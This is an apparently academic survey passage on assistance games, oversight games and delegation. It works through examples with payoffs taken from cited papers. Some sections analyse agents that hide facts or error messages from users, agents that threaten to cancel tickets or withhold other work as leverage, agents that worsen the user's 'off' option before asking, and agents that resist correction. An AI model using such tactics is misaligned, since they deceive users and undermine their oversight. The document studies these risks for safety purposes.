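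Every optimal pair in this game involves observation interference. The agent removes facts about availability to convey a more important fact about compatibility. The user doesn't have to know about the interference, since she can take the shortened list at face value and still choose correctly.

Removing entries from a list can count as interference when we judge the action alone but not when we judge the agent's whole policy. A shortened list is less informative than a full one to someone who doesn't know why entries are missing. But a user who knows that the agent removes only incompatible versions learns from the shortened list which ones are compatible, and she couldn't have learned that from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for policies. A policy interferes if another policy with the same effects on the world and the same immediate rewards would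 give the human strictly more information, given how the agent's actions depend on what it has seen.

They prove that there is always an optimal pair in which the agent's policy doesn't interfere in this sense. If the agent's policy in some optimal pair does interfere, it can be replaced with the more informative one. The human can then add the missing noise herself and behave exactly as before, so the payoff doesn't fall. To ensure that these replacements end, they select the optimal policy that leaves her least uncertain about the world.

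The theorem requires a shared payoff and a human who knows the agent's policy and plays her half of the optimal pair. It compares only policies that have the same effects on the world, so it doesn't rule out trading the human's information for some other benefit. It also shows only that at least one optimal pair involves no interference; others may. Even in a pair without interference, the agent may block individual signals, for example by overwriting a crude thermometer reading with its own better estimate.

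If the agent has no private information, or if it can send the human unlimited free messages, there is an optimal pair in which it never takes an interfering action. In the CUDA example, it could use a message to tell her which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to remain in practice because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

A shared payoff can give an agent an incentive to reveal its failures. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an agent tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is switched off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, she should not run it, and the pair earns 0. If the agent switches logging on first, she can check whether the installation worked and run the experiment only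 if it did, for an average payoff of 0.5. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which agents trained to earn human approval can have an incentive to hide error messages.

### When the human does not play her part

The argument that more information can't hurt assumes that the human uses it well. Garber and colleagues also study a human who infers nothing from the agent's decision to wait. In their example, she is equally likely to be in any of three situations, and the agent independently sees one of two equally likely signals, A or B. In the first situation, the action earns 1. In the second, it earns 2 after signal A and −3 after signal B. In the third, it loses 4.

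If she can tell all three situations apart, she refuses in the second, where the average payoff is −0.5, and the pair earns 1/3. If she can recognise only the third, she agrees in the other two, where the average payoff is 0.25. The agent then asks after signal A and switches itself off after signal B, and the pair earns 1/2. If she realised that the agent asks only after signal A, she would earn 1/2 in either case, but if she ignores this, an agent that shares her payoff does better when she knows less.

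Emmons and colleagues describe a similar problem with a human who always picks the option that looks best at the moment. A user is choosing between two computers for a job, both built for ordinary processing. She cares slightly about the brand of processor and much more about whether a computer is built for graphics processing. Later, the agent will have to choose between an ordinary computer and a graphics computer for her. It can learn her stronger preference from her current choice if it makes one of the two computers look like a graphics machine.

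If the preferences are independent and evenly split, this lowers the payoff from the current job by 0.5 on average and raises the payoff from the later one by 5. Here the agent interferes at the level of its policy as well as its actions. An optimal pair of policies without interference exists, but it would require the user to ignore the processor brands and use her choice as a coded message about graphics machines. It would be simpler to let her state her preference. Emmons and colleagues prove that this kind of interference is unnecessary when the agent and the user can exchange messages freely.

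They use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the agent's policy can still hold calibrated beliefs. A user who knows that the display is sometimes false can allow for this. But if nobody has told her, the agent has misled her about which machines are available, whatever its reasons.

Interference can also help a human who makes mistakes. In another example, a user chooses between two options for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual page tells her which is better and by how much, while a short summary omits the difference in value. If she is more likely to make mistakes when the options are close in value, she gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and about 3.86 with the full page.

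Emmons and colleagues suggest that the manual page is harder to understand, but their model doesn't include any difficulty in reading it. The gain of less than 2% arises because the full page sometimes reveals that little is at stake, which makes the simulated user careless. The gain is therefore weak evidence that shorter explanations improve real decisions, but it does show that an agent built on this model of human error could have a reason to leave facts out.

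Emmons and colleagues simulated a human choosing one of five products, with 30,000 trials per setting. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The human could see the first number for every product, and the agent could see the second for some of them. Before she chose, the agent could hide up to four products. When the agent had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding. But the human couldn't use what she alone knew about a hidden product, so hiding too many lowered the payoff if she chose carefully. If she chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four products, leaving her only one. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future agents could tell users when they have hidden something and let them override it.

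## Planning for replies that come later or repeatedly

So far, the agent has mostly received one reply and acted on it once. But a person who works with an assistant all afternoon gives it dozens of replies, and the assistant has to keep working between them. So its contingent policy has to cover sequences of replies, including ones that haven't arrived yet.

The assistance game already lets the agent's action depend on everything it has seen so far. The number of possible histories grows quickly, even if they differ only in the replies. With three possible replies per round, there are three histories after one round, nine after two and 243 after five. Over five rounds, a policy that picks one of three actions after each reply has to specify an action for 363 histories. There are about 10¹⁷³ such policies, compared with 27 for a single round.

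### The belief as a summary of the history

Many of these histories differ in ways that don't matter. Everything the past replies reveal about the human's preference is contained in the agent's belief b, the probability it assigns to each possible preference θ. After a reply h in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × σ(h | s, θ)

where σ(h | s, θ) is the probability that a human with preference θ would give that reply in that state. If her replies depend only on the state and her preference, two histories that end in the same state with the same belief call for the same plan from then on. The agent can therefore plan on the pair (s, b) and forget the rest. The best achievable value satisfies

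V(s, b) = max over a of { E[r] + γ E[V(s′, b′)] }

where r is the immediate payoff, γ is the discount on later payoffs, and the second average runs over the states and replies that might come next. An action can be worth taking because it leads to a better state, or because it leads to a more informative reply.

In the earlier subscription example, cancelling is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Suppose the agent may ask the user twice, and each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong.

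After a "yes", the probability that cancelling is right rises to 94%. A second question would be pointless, because a "no" would only bring the probability back to 80%, and the agent would still cancel. After a "no", the probability falls to 50%, and cancelling would lose 5 on average. If the agent asks again, the user says "yes" half the time, which brings the probability back to 80%, where cancelling earns 4 on average. Asking again after a "no" is therefore worth 2. If the second question is free, the average payoff rises from 5.6 to 6.24.

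Users would probably find this assistant irritating, and the calculation overstates the value of asking again. A user who misread the question once may misread it again, and if she always repeats her first answer, the second question gives the agent no new information. The agent also treats her "no" as evidence, when she probably meant it as an instruction.

### Why exact planning is out of reach

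Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that if the human's policy is fixed, finding the agent's best response amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, note that solving such a process is PSPACE-hard in general. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, so a PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Efficient methods exist when the decision-maker can see the full state, including the goal.

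The difference comes from the agent's belief, which is a list of probabilities and so can take infinitely many values. Rounding the probabilities helps only when there are few possible preferences. If the agent rounds each probability to the nearest percentage point, there are 5,151 possible beliefs for three preferences and about four trillion for ten.

### Preparing for an answer that has not come

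The problem becomes much easier if the agent's belief about what the human wants changes only once. Turner and colleagues study a game in which the human says nothing at first and then, at a random moment, tells the agent exactly what she wants. The agent learns nothing about her preference until then, and afterwards it does what is best for her, so the only open question is what it should do while it waits.

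One of their examples is an empty restaurant where customers are expected but their orders are unknown. Suppose a kitchen robot has an hour before the first order, which is equally likely to be any of three dishes, all made from the same stock. Its options, with invented payoffs, are as follows.

- **Make the stock.** Any of the three dishes is then worth 9.
- **Cook one dish completely.** This is worth 10 if the customer orders that dish and 4 if the robot has to start another one in a hurry, for an average of 6.
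- **Wait.** Any dish is then worth 4.

The best policy is to make the stock and then finish whichever dish the customer orders. Making the stock earns nothing by itself, since nobody wants to eat it plain, but it is useful for all three replies. Cooking a complete dish in advance would be better only if the customer wanted that dish with probability above 5/6.

The regret bounds that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove for repeated play don't cover this problem, because each round starts afresh, so an early action can't help or hinder a later one.

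Turner and colleagues prove that the value of any waiting policy is the sum of two parts. One is the average reward the agent collects before the reply, given its uncertainty. The other is its ability, from the state it has reached by then, to achieve the range of goals the human might reveal. They measure this ability by calculating the best the agent could do from that state for each possible goal, then averaging the results.

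If the human replies with a fixed probability p at each step, the agent can plan as if it had an ordinary reward that depends only on the state:

R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*(s)]

R(s) is the true reward in state s, and V*(s) is the value of the best plan from s once the agent knows that reward. The averages are over the possible preferences. The agent discounts later rewards by (1 − p)γ instead of γ. With a fixed p, the best plan doesn't depend on how long the agent has already waited. The hard planning problem thus becomes one that standard methods solve efficiently.

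Suppose a delivery robot waiting for its user's reply can either sort parcels in a remote storeroom, which earns 1 per step on average, or stand by the lift, which earns nothing. Once it knows what the user wants, its remaining work is worth 10 if it starts from the storeroom and 20 if it starts from the lift. If the reply arrives with probability p at each step, waiting by the lift is better when 20p > (1 − p) + 10p, or p > 1/11. The robot should therefore wait by the lift if the expected wait is less than 11 steps, and sort parcels if it is longer.

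Turner and colleagues developed the model to explain a safety technique that penalises an agent for side effects. In one of their test environments, a robot can reach its goal by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate gets stuck permanently. The reward for reaching the goal doesn't depend on the crate, but a person might later turn out to care about it. In the model, the agent takes its average reward and subtracts p/(1 − p) times the future value it has given up compared with following some default policy. An irreversible step therefore counts against a plan because it leaves the agent less able to act on some of the replies the human might give.

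Keeping options open can also be dangerous. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent might prevent people from correcting it so it can keep pursuing its current objective, or move so far away that nobody can easily reach it. Their theorem rules out both cases by assuming that the agent's actions don't affect when the reply comes. An agent that could delay the reply or ask for it sooner would need a different analysis.

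### One plan for each intent

*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar simplification to a car approaching a pedestrian in the middle of the road. She will probably keep walking to the right, but she has just turned her head and may go back to the left. Her next steps serve as the reply, although she doesn't mean them as one.

A contingency game gives the car one complete trajectory for each possible intent. The trajectories must begin with the same stretch, because the car has to steer before it knows which intent is correct. They can separate only at the branching time, t_b, when the model assumes that the pedestrian's intent becomes clear. The car minimises

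Σ b(θ) J(z_θ, y_θ)

where b(θ) is the probability of intent θ, J is the car's cost, z_θ is its trajectory for that intent and y_θ is the pedestrian's. All the trajectories must use the same controls before t_b. There is one version of the pedestrian for each intent, and each version chooses her own best path given what the car would do in her case. The solution is an equilibrium among all of them.

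Suppose the pedestrian keeps going right with probability 0.9. If the car holds its speed, it loses no time if she keeps going but hits her if she turns back. If it eases off and then adapts, it might lose 2 seconds if she keeps going and 5 if she turns back, for an average of 2.3. If it stops completely, it might lose 10 seconds in both cases. A planner that had to fix a single path for the whole encounter might have to stop the car, since she could block either side of the road. Easing off is attractive only because the plan lets the car choose a side soon afterwards.

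Different choices of the branching time t_b reproduce a range of older methods. If t_b is at the start, the car has a separate plan for each intent and no shared stretch, so it must commit to one plan immediately. Peters and colleagues show that when two intents are equally likely, the car chooses the wrong plan half the time, which puts it on a collision course. If t_b is at the end of the planning period, the car follows one path that must be safe for both intents, and it brakes hard. In simulated driving scenarios, they found that contingency games produce behaviour between these extremes. When one intent is likelier, the car creeps forward on a path that favours it while keeping a workable plan for the other.

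In practice, the car replans at short intervals, updating its belief and its estimate of the branching time. An estimate that is too early can be dangerous, because the planner may choose initial actions that leave the car with no good way to continue if the uncertainty lasts longer.

Peters and colleagues also give the car no way to speed up its own learning. They note that games in which players plan to gain information are generally intractable, so in their model the car becomes certain at t_b whatever it does. An assistant that can ask a question needs a model in which its actions can speed up its learning.

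The pedestrian doesn't share the car's payoff. Each minimises its own cost, she by crossing and the car by passing, so an equilibrium between them needn't be good for both. The car also hasn't communicated its plan to her. A contingency game therefore produces a contingent policy but not a proposal, and the guarantees for assistance games don't apply to it. It does provide a workable way to compute a first step that fits several later replies.

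### Keeping a long-term goal while adapting

A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead can stay safe and still fail at its task. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) gives the example of a car that avoids every collision but misses its motorway exit because it never pushes its way into the right-hand lane.

The controller has two layers. The upper layer takes a long-term specification written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what always or eventually happens. For a robot moving between five regions, the specification might require it to fulfil every lasting request to enter a region, and never to share region 1 with another robot or region 4 with a person.

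The upper layer computes a strategy template instead of one fixed plan. The template lists moves the robot must never make, moves it may make only finitely often, and groups of moves from which it must keep choosing if the opportunity keeps coming up. If the template is winning, every plan that obeys these rules fulfils the specification, so the robot can wait to choose one until it sees what others are doing.

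The lower layer then solves a contingency game in each situation. If the robot has to enter region 1 while another robot is there, it plans for the different intents the other robot might have. If the other robot intends to stay, the robot should travel through region 4 to region 2, where it can ask the other robot to leave. If the other robot is already leaving, the robot should head for region 1 and wait outside. Until the intent is clear, the robot follows a blend of these paths, weighted by how likely each intent is.

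The guarantee holds only if others behave as the specification assumes. In this example, it assumes that the other robot will leave region 1 when the first robot asks from region 2. If the other robot ignores the request, no plan can guarantee that the first robot will get in. Schweppe and Schmuck tested the controller in a driving simulation and on physical robots, using a new approximate solver that runs fast enough for real-time control. They are more concerned with robots that must keep moving than with agents that have time to ask.

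### Play or ask, trust or oversee

An agent that works for hours also has to decide at every step whether to ask the human. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a simple layer around an already trained agent that cannot be changed. At each step, the trained agent proposes an action, and the layer either lets it go ahead ("play") or refers it to the human ("ask"). At the same time, the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

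If the layer asks and the human oversees, she can replace the proposed action, approve it or shut the system down. Otherwise, the action goes ahead. She can't stop an action that the agent didn't refer to her, because the model is meant for situations in which forced intervention is impractical or impossible.

The two choices are simultaneous because a person can't watch every decision and has to divide her attention in advance. "Oversee" is closer to watching the screen than to answering a message, and the agent doesn't know whether she is watching when it decides to ask.

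Overman and Bayati usually give both players the same reward, which includes a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and for overseeing. In their first experiment, the large penalty is 50 and the small ones are 0.1 each. The payoffs from a single decision, ignoring a tiny penalty for each step, are as follows.

| Agent and human | Proposed step is safe | Proposed step leads into lava |
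|---|---|---|
| Play, trust | 0 | −50 |
| Play, oversee | −0.1 | −50.1 |
| Ask, trust | −0.1 | −50.1 |
| Ask, oversee | −0.2 | −0.2 |

When the step is safe, the best pair of actions is for the agent to play and the human to trust. When the step leads into lava, the best pair is to ask and oversee, but playing and trusting is also an equilibrium. Asking loses another 0.1 and prevents nothing if the human isn't watching, and so does watching if the agent never asks. Neither side can fix this alone, as with the user who typed "go ahead" to everything.

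### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing. It says that if the switch doesn't lower the agent's own value, it doesn't lower the human's either, provided that several conditions hold:

1. **The game is a Markov potential game.** There must be a single function Φ of both policies such that whenever one player changes its own policy, its value changes by exactly as much as Φ does.
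2. **Being asked is no benefit in itself.** The human's value is Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's policy. This remainder must not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing.
3. **The change is local.** The agent changes its choice in one state, and the human's policy stays the same.

The switch doesn't lower the agent's value, so by the first condition it doesn't lower Φ. The human's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in her remainder. Neither change is negative, so her value doesn't fall.

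The theorem also implies that if asking in some state would make the human better off than playing, it would make the agent better off too, so the agent has a reason to ask. The agent may still ask more often than she would like, since the theorem doesn't rule out requests that benefit only the agent.

When both players have the same reward, the conditions hold automatically and the theorem is almost trivial, because whatever raises one player's value raises the other's. Overman and Bayati also give an arrangement with separate rewards, based on strict shutdown, that satisfies the conditions. In general, though, a designer has to build the interface so that the conditions hold, and the potential function already links the two sides' interests.

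The third condition allows the bad equilibrium in the table. If the human trusts and the step leads into lava, switching from ask to play raises both values from −50.1 to −50, so the theorem holds even though the agent walks into the lava.

A second theorem shows that if the players share rewards and at least one pair of policies never takes an unsafe action, then some such pair needs the least oversight. Neither player can reduce the oversight further by changing only its own policy without risking an unsafe action. The theorem does not show that two players who learn separately will find such a pair.

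The guarantee weakens gradually as interests diverge. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the human's value by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the bound is 400κ, so a difference of 0.1 per step allows a loss of 40, nearly as much as one step into the lava. This is a worst case, but small differences can add up over a long task.

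### Learning when to ask

In the experiment with lava, the trained agent had learned an efficient route across a 10-by-12 grid. Overman and Bayati then put lava in three places along that route. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, so overseeing only replaced the proposed step with a random safe one.

The two sides learned separately. About 15% of steps were unsafe at first, and none were after 2,500 of the 5,000 training rounds. Both sides intervened about half the time at first and 28.2% of the time by the end. Under the final policies, the agent asked for and received oversight near the lava, acted on its own elsewhere and still reached the goal.

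The starting point probably helped the players avoid the bad equilibrium. Under the payoffs in the table, asking about a step into lava is better than playing if the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time, and the same threshold applies to her choice to oversee. Two players who each intervene half the time are far above that threshold, but a supervisor who has approved thousands of harmless actions in a row might fall below it.

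A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as email, payment services and smart locks. In one, a user asks the assistant to place her first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but doesn't say what to buy or how much. The scenarios averaged two or three risky decisions each, and at those points only the combination of asking and overseeing guaranteed a safe continuation. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one as the layer that chooses between playing and asking, the other as the human.

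Over ten runs, the average test reward levelled off at 8.4, with a standard deviation of 2.1. The learned policies reportedly reduced safety violations by coordinating at the risky points. This is evidence that two language models can learn to work together in this way, but we can infer little from it about human supervisors, who get tired and don't adjust their attention by gradient descent.

### Repeated rounds with private information on both sides

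Both players in the Oversight Game can see the full situation and know the rewards. Tong uses the same four combinations but gives each side private information. Only beliefs carry over from one round to the next, so each request affects what both sides will think later.

The warehouse operator from the previous section puts the probability that the shelf is damaged at 30%, just below the roughly 34% at which she would step in. Suppose the shelf is damaged and stays that way, and the robot goes ahead in the first round. In Tong's example, a damaged shelf makes the stack topple 70% of the time and makes the robot drop the item 20% of the time. Neither happens with a sound shelf, so either outcome would make the operator certain of the damage. The remaining 10% of the time, the pick looks normal but something is unstable afterwards. This is twice as likely with a damaged shelf as with a sound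 one, so it would raise her probability to 46%. She would therefore be ready to step in the next time after any of these outcomes, but the first round would have lost 840 on average by then.

She can also learn from a request, if she understands what it signals. But because she chooses before she sees the request, she can't use what she learned until the next round. In the warehouse, an early request would gain nothing, because the outcome would have changed her mind anyway. It would be more useful when damage takes a long time to show. An interface that let her read the request before deciding would remove the delay.

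The robot also learns from asking, because when it plays instead, it never finds out whether the operator would have stepped in. Suppose it has found damage, she understands its requests, and it thinks there is only a 10% chance that she would want to stop the action. In a single round, asking saves 84 on average but lowers the payoff by 100, a net loss of 16. If the same decision comes up twice, asking the first time still loses 16 but reveals what she wants. If she does want to stop the action, the robot gains 740 by asking again. Since the chance of that is 10%, the plan is worth 58 more on average than never asking. An agent that judges each request only by its immediate effect may never ask, and so may never find out that asking is worthwhile.

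Tong gives exact solutions for one round and only a partial analysis of several rounds. If actions also changed the physical world, their effects on the world, on both sides' beliefs and on later chances to correct the agent would all depend on one another. Tong leaves this case as the main open problem.

### A larger test in Minecraft

Most experiments with assistance games have used tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals, but Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, and only the human knows what it should look like. The building site is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position can hold one of ten kinds of block, counting air. There are over 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so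 incorrectly loses 1 point.

Nobody could store a separate probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, let alone plan for every possible belief about them. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used method that learns by trial and error without predicting what will happen. An assistant trained with PPO learned to build houses when it knew the design but barely helped when it didn't. Without knowing the goal, it made many mistakes early in training, and it mostly learned from them to build little or nothing.

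AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which combined a neural network with search to play board games. It separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts what the human will do next and what reward each action will bring. A search procedure uses these predictions to look ahead through possible sequences of actions and human responses, and the network learns from the results.

To compare the methods, they paired each assistant with a simulated human trained to imitate people and tested the pair on 1,000 houses the assistant had not seen.

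| Assistant | Share of house completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human did 21% less work and the pair completed more of the house. Switching off the search after training made no meaningful difference, apparently because the network had already learned what looking ahead would have added.

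Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistant with real people, who needed significantly fewer actions to build with it than alone. Participants rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. This is much better evidence than simulations alone, because the assistant was trained with a model of people that was bound to be wrong in places.

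Some of the assistant's behaviour resembles the policies that the theory recommends. After watching the human mark the outline, it dug out a foundation, a step that requires little knowledge of the final design, much as stock can be used in several dishes. When it had built the walls too high, the human broke a single block, and the assistant responded to that one reply by removing the rest of the extra blocks itself.

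The assistant never told its users what each reply would lead to. Its contingent policy is encoded in the weights of a neural network, so users could learn it only by watching the assistant. That was good enough for building houses, where a wrong block loses one point and either player can break it. Users of an assistant that sends emails or deletes files would have fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

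## What changes when the agent's aims differ from the human's

An agent that shares the human's payoff doesn't need to be bound by its announced policy if the two are following an optimal policy pair. Suppose the human gives a certain reply with probability p > 0, and after that reply another action would earn g more on average than the announced one. Switching to that action would raise the pair's average payoff by p × g, which is impossible because no pair earns more than an optimal one.

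The proof doesn't cover suboptimal menus. In the hotel example, an agent that had offered X or Y did better to book Z when the user picked Y. The proof also doesn't cover replies that the human never gives, since p is then zero and the agent can announce any action after them. These replies become important when the agent and the human want different things, because the agent can threaten to respond badly to a reply, and if the threat works, the human never gives that reply.

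### A promise the agent would rather break

Suppose an agent books flights, and its owner earns a commission on some of them. The user has to authorise any payment. She wants a cheap flight, X, but the agent's owner earns more from Y, which is more expensive.

| Outcome | Human | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 3 |
| Y | 4 | 8 |
| Off (no booking) | 0 | 0 |

The agent's best proposal is to book Y if the human says "yes" and switch itself off if she says "no". Y is worth 4 to her and switching the agent off is worth 0, so she says "yes". This leaves her 6 worse off than X would have, even though the off switch works and the agent told her exactly what each reply would lead to.

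Asking for X doesn't help the user. If the agent promises to book X on request and she authorises the payment, it earns 3 by keeping the promise and 8 by booking Y, so it books Y unless something binds it to the promise. She will authorise the payment even if she expects this, because Y is better for her than no flight.

Being unable to commit can hurt the agent too. If Y were worth −4 to the user, she would refuse to authorise anything, and both sides would get 0. If the agent could bind itself to book X, it would earn 3 and she would get 10. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) makes the same point about companies. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a company's privileges because it gives the company the power to make a promise. Without it, nobody could safely lend the company money.

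The user can also gain by binding herself. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet that he will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Similarly, if the payment system of the user's employer rejects flight Y, the agent can only choose between earning 3 from X and earning nothing. But if the agent has already bound itself to offer only Y, the employer's rule leaves the user without a flight.

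### Control over the question

The agent does well in the flight example because it decides what "yes" will mean. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, call a player in this position an agenda setter. Their setter is an official, such as a school superintendent, who puts a budget to a vote and wants it as large as possible. If the voters reject it, a fall-back budget takes effect, usually one the law specifies.

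If a voter's ideal budget is 100 and she dislikes overspending and underspending equally, she will accept anything up to 120 when the fall-back is 80. When the fall-back is 0, she will accept up to 200, twice what she wants. Romer and Rosenthal prove a similar result for majority votes: lowering the fall-back never reduces the budget that the setter can get approved, as long as the fall-back is below the median voter's ideal. Most voters may therefore be better off if the setter can raise some tax without asking them, because a "no" vote then no longer means closing the schools.

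A user's fallback is to switch the agent off. If she has to fly tomorrow and has no other way to book, switching it off might be worth −5 to her instead of 0, so she would agree to a flight worth −3. A working off switch therefore protects a user less if she depends heavily on the agent.

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter knows the voters' preferences. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who doesn't know what the other side will refuse. The fall-back is 0 and the proposer's ideal is 1. The other player, the vetoer, has an ideal point v that only she knows. The proposer can offer a menu of options, and the vetoer picks one or rejects them all.

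Suppose the proposer wants the outcome to be as close to 1 as possible, and the probability density of v falls linearly from its peak at 0 to zero at 1. If the proposer offers only 1, the vetoer accepts when v is above one half, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average outcome is 0.25. The best single offer is 2/3, which gives an average of about 0.30. Letting the vetoer choose any point between 0 and 1 gives her exactly what she wants and raises the average to 0.33. If the density instead rises linearly, offering only 1 gives an average of 0.75, while letting her choose any point gives 0.67, so the proposer should not compromise.

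Keeping her preferences private therefore protects the human here. In an assistance game, she would want the agent to know them. But if she tells an agent that works on commission exactly how much she would put up with, she may get a worse offer. Kartik and colleagues also find that, when the menu is an interval, the vetoer gets less choice if her preferences are likely to be close to the proposer's, because she is less likely to refuse.

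### When "no" leads to something worse than "off"

Suppose the agent can also cancel a ticket the user already holds. This outcome, Z, is worth −5 to her and −1 to the agent. The agent needs her authorisation to buy anything, but not to cancel. It would like to sell her a holiday package worth −3 to her and 12 to its owner. She would say "no" if that led to "off". The agent therefore announces that it will buy the package if she says "yes" and cancel her ticket if she says "no". If she believes this, she agrees, because losing 3 is better than losing 5.

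The user should believe the agent's threat to cancel only if the agent is bound to carry it out. After a "no", cancelling earns the agent −1 and doing nothing earns it 0, so an unbound agent would do nothing. A user who knows these payoffs can then safely refuse. If the agent is bound, she gives in, so the agent never has to cancel and avoids the −1.

Schelling describes a kind of threat that the threatener has no wish to carry out, before or after the event, but may still want to be bound to. In one of his games, binding oneself to a single action is not enough. The threatening side can succeed only by committing to one action if the other side gives way and another if it does not, which makes the threat a contingent policy.

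Some threats work only if the agent also makes a promise. Suppose that once the user authorises a payment, the agent could make an even worse purchase, worth −8 to her and 15 to its owner. She would then do better to refuse and lose the ticket. To sell her the package, the agent has to commit to buying only the package if she says "yes" and cancelling the ticket if she says "no", though it would rather do neither.

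Schelling observed that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments. To explain the theory, he imagined a culture in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Software might come closer to this than people do, since a designer can write a rule into code that the agent cannot alter. But such code would make threats believable as well as promises, so a designer should bind the agent only to replies whose outcomes are at least as good for the human as "off".

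An agent with several jobs can also use one as leverage in another. Schelling describes two games, one in which the players' interests conflict and one in which they coincide. Neither game allows a threat when played alone, but when the two are played together, either player can threaten to spoil the second unless it gets its way in the first. For example, an assistant that books travel and files expense claims could threaten to leave the claims unfiled unless the user buys the more expensive flight. Schelling advises the threatened side to keep the two issues on separate agendas, or to give each to a different representative who is paid only for the result of that game. A user could do something similar by giving the two jobs to unrelated agents.

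### What a reliable "off" reply guarantees

Even if we know nothing about the agent's aims, a reliable "off" reply limits how badly a human who knows the agent's policy can do. She can choose the reply that is best for her. If "off" is always worth 0 to her, including any loss from replying, her best reply is worth at least 0, whatever the other replies lead to.

If the user is unsure about the outcomes, the guarantee holds only on average. A user with calibrated beliefs says "yes" when she expects to gain, but she will sometimes lose, as in the File Deletion game.

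The floor is the payoff from the best reliable reply, so adding reliable replies can raise it. If a user can always get flight X by asking for it, she can't end up with less than its payoff of 10. In the notation for menus, the floor is V_θ(S), where S now contains only the replies whose outcomes are guaranteed.

The floor leaves several problems open:

- **The outcome may be far below her best option.** A floor of 0 is compatible with 4, 10 or 0.01. The agent can keep most of the benefit for itself by offering her something barely better than "off".
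- **She may choose wrongly.** If the agent has misled her about what "yes" leads to, or she misreads the message, she can end up below 0.
- **The agent may not wait for her reply.** If it acts without asking and she finds out too late, the "off" reply does not help her.
- **The agent may change what "off" is worth.** It could cancel her old ticket first and then ask whether to buy a replacement. Saying "off" would now leave her without a ticket, at −5. She would accept a replacement that left her at −3 overall.

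In the last case, the off switch works and the agent tells the truth, but the harm has already happened, so the agent doesn't need to bind itself to anything. Schelling discusses related tactics under the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves the other driver to avoid the crash. Romer and Rosenthal's model excludes such moves by putting the fall-back outside the setter's control. An off switch protects a user against them only if it is available before the agent takes its first harmful step and the agent describes that step as part of its plan.

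### When the human sets the limits

In the flight example, the agent knows all the payoffs and also writes the rule. Economists who study delegation usually consider the opposite case, in which the less-informed side writes the rule and the better-informed side chooses within it. This literature follows the work of Bengt Holmström, including *On The Theory of Delegation*. In *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), for example, a principal commits to a set of permitted decisions, and an informed but biased agent picks the one it prefers.

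Suppose a user lets an AI agent rent servers for a job. The job is equally likely to need any number of servers from 0 to 100, and only the agent knows the number. The agent always wants 20 more than the job needs. The user's loss is the square of the difference between the number rented and the number needed. Her options compare as follows.

| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The user always rents 50 | 833 |
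| The agent chooses freely | 400 |
| The agent chooses, up to a limit of 80 | 293 |

The best limit is 100 minus the agent's bias, so if the agent wants 40 extra machines, she should lower the limit to 60. At a bias of 50 or more, the limit is 50 and the agent always rents that many, so she might as well choose the number herself.

An agent whose aims are closer to the user's gets more freedom. Kartik and colleagues note that Holmström proved a general version of this for rules that permit an interval of actions. Their own result is the opposite because their proposer offers the vetoer a choice only to avoid a veto, not to benefit from her knowledge.

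When the agent's aims differ from the human's, the human is the one who has to commit in advance. Suppose the agent prefers to rent more machines than the job needs. If it rents 50, she can infer that the job needs 30 and will be tempted to cancel the other 20. But if she did this regularly, the agent would start renting more to compensate, and she could no longer infer from its choice what the job needs. She does better to set a limit, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted actions, and keep to it. The limit also restricts what the agent can propose to do after any of her replies.

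### An agent with the wrong idea of her preferences

An agent can also have different aims by accident. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* studies agents that are meant to maximise the human's payoff but have a mistaken model of it.

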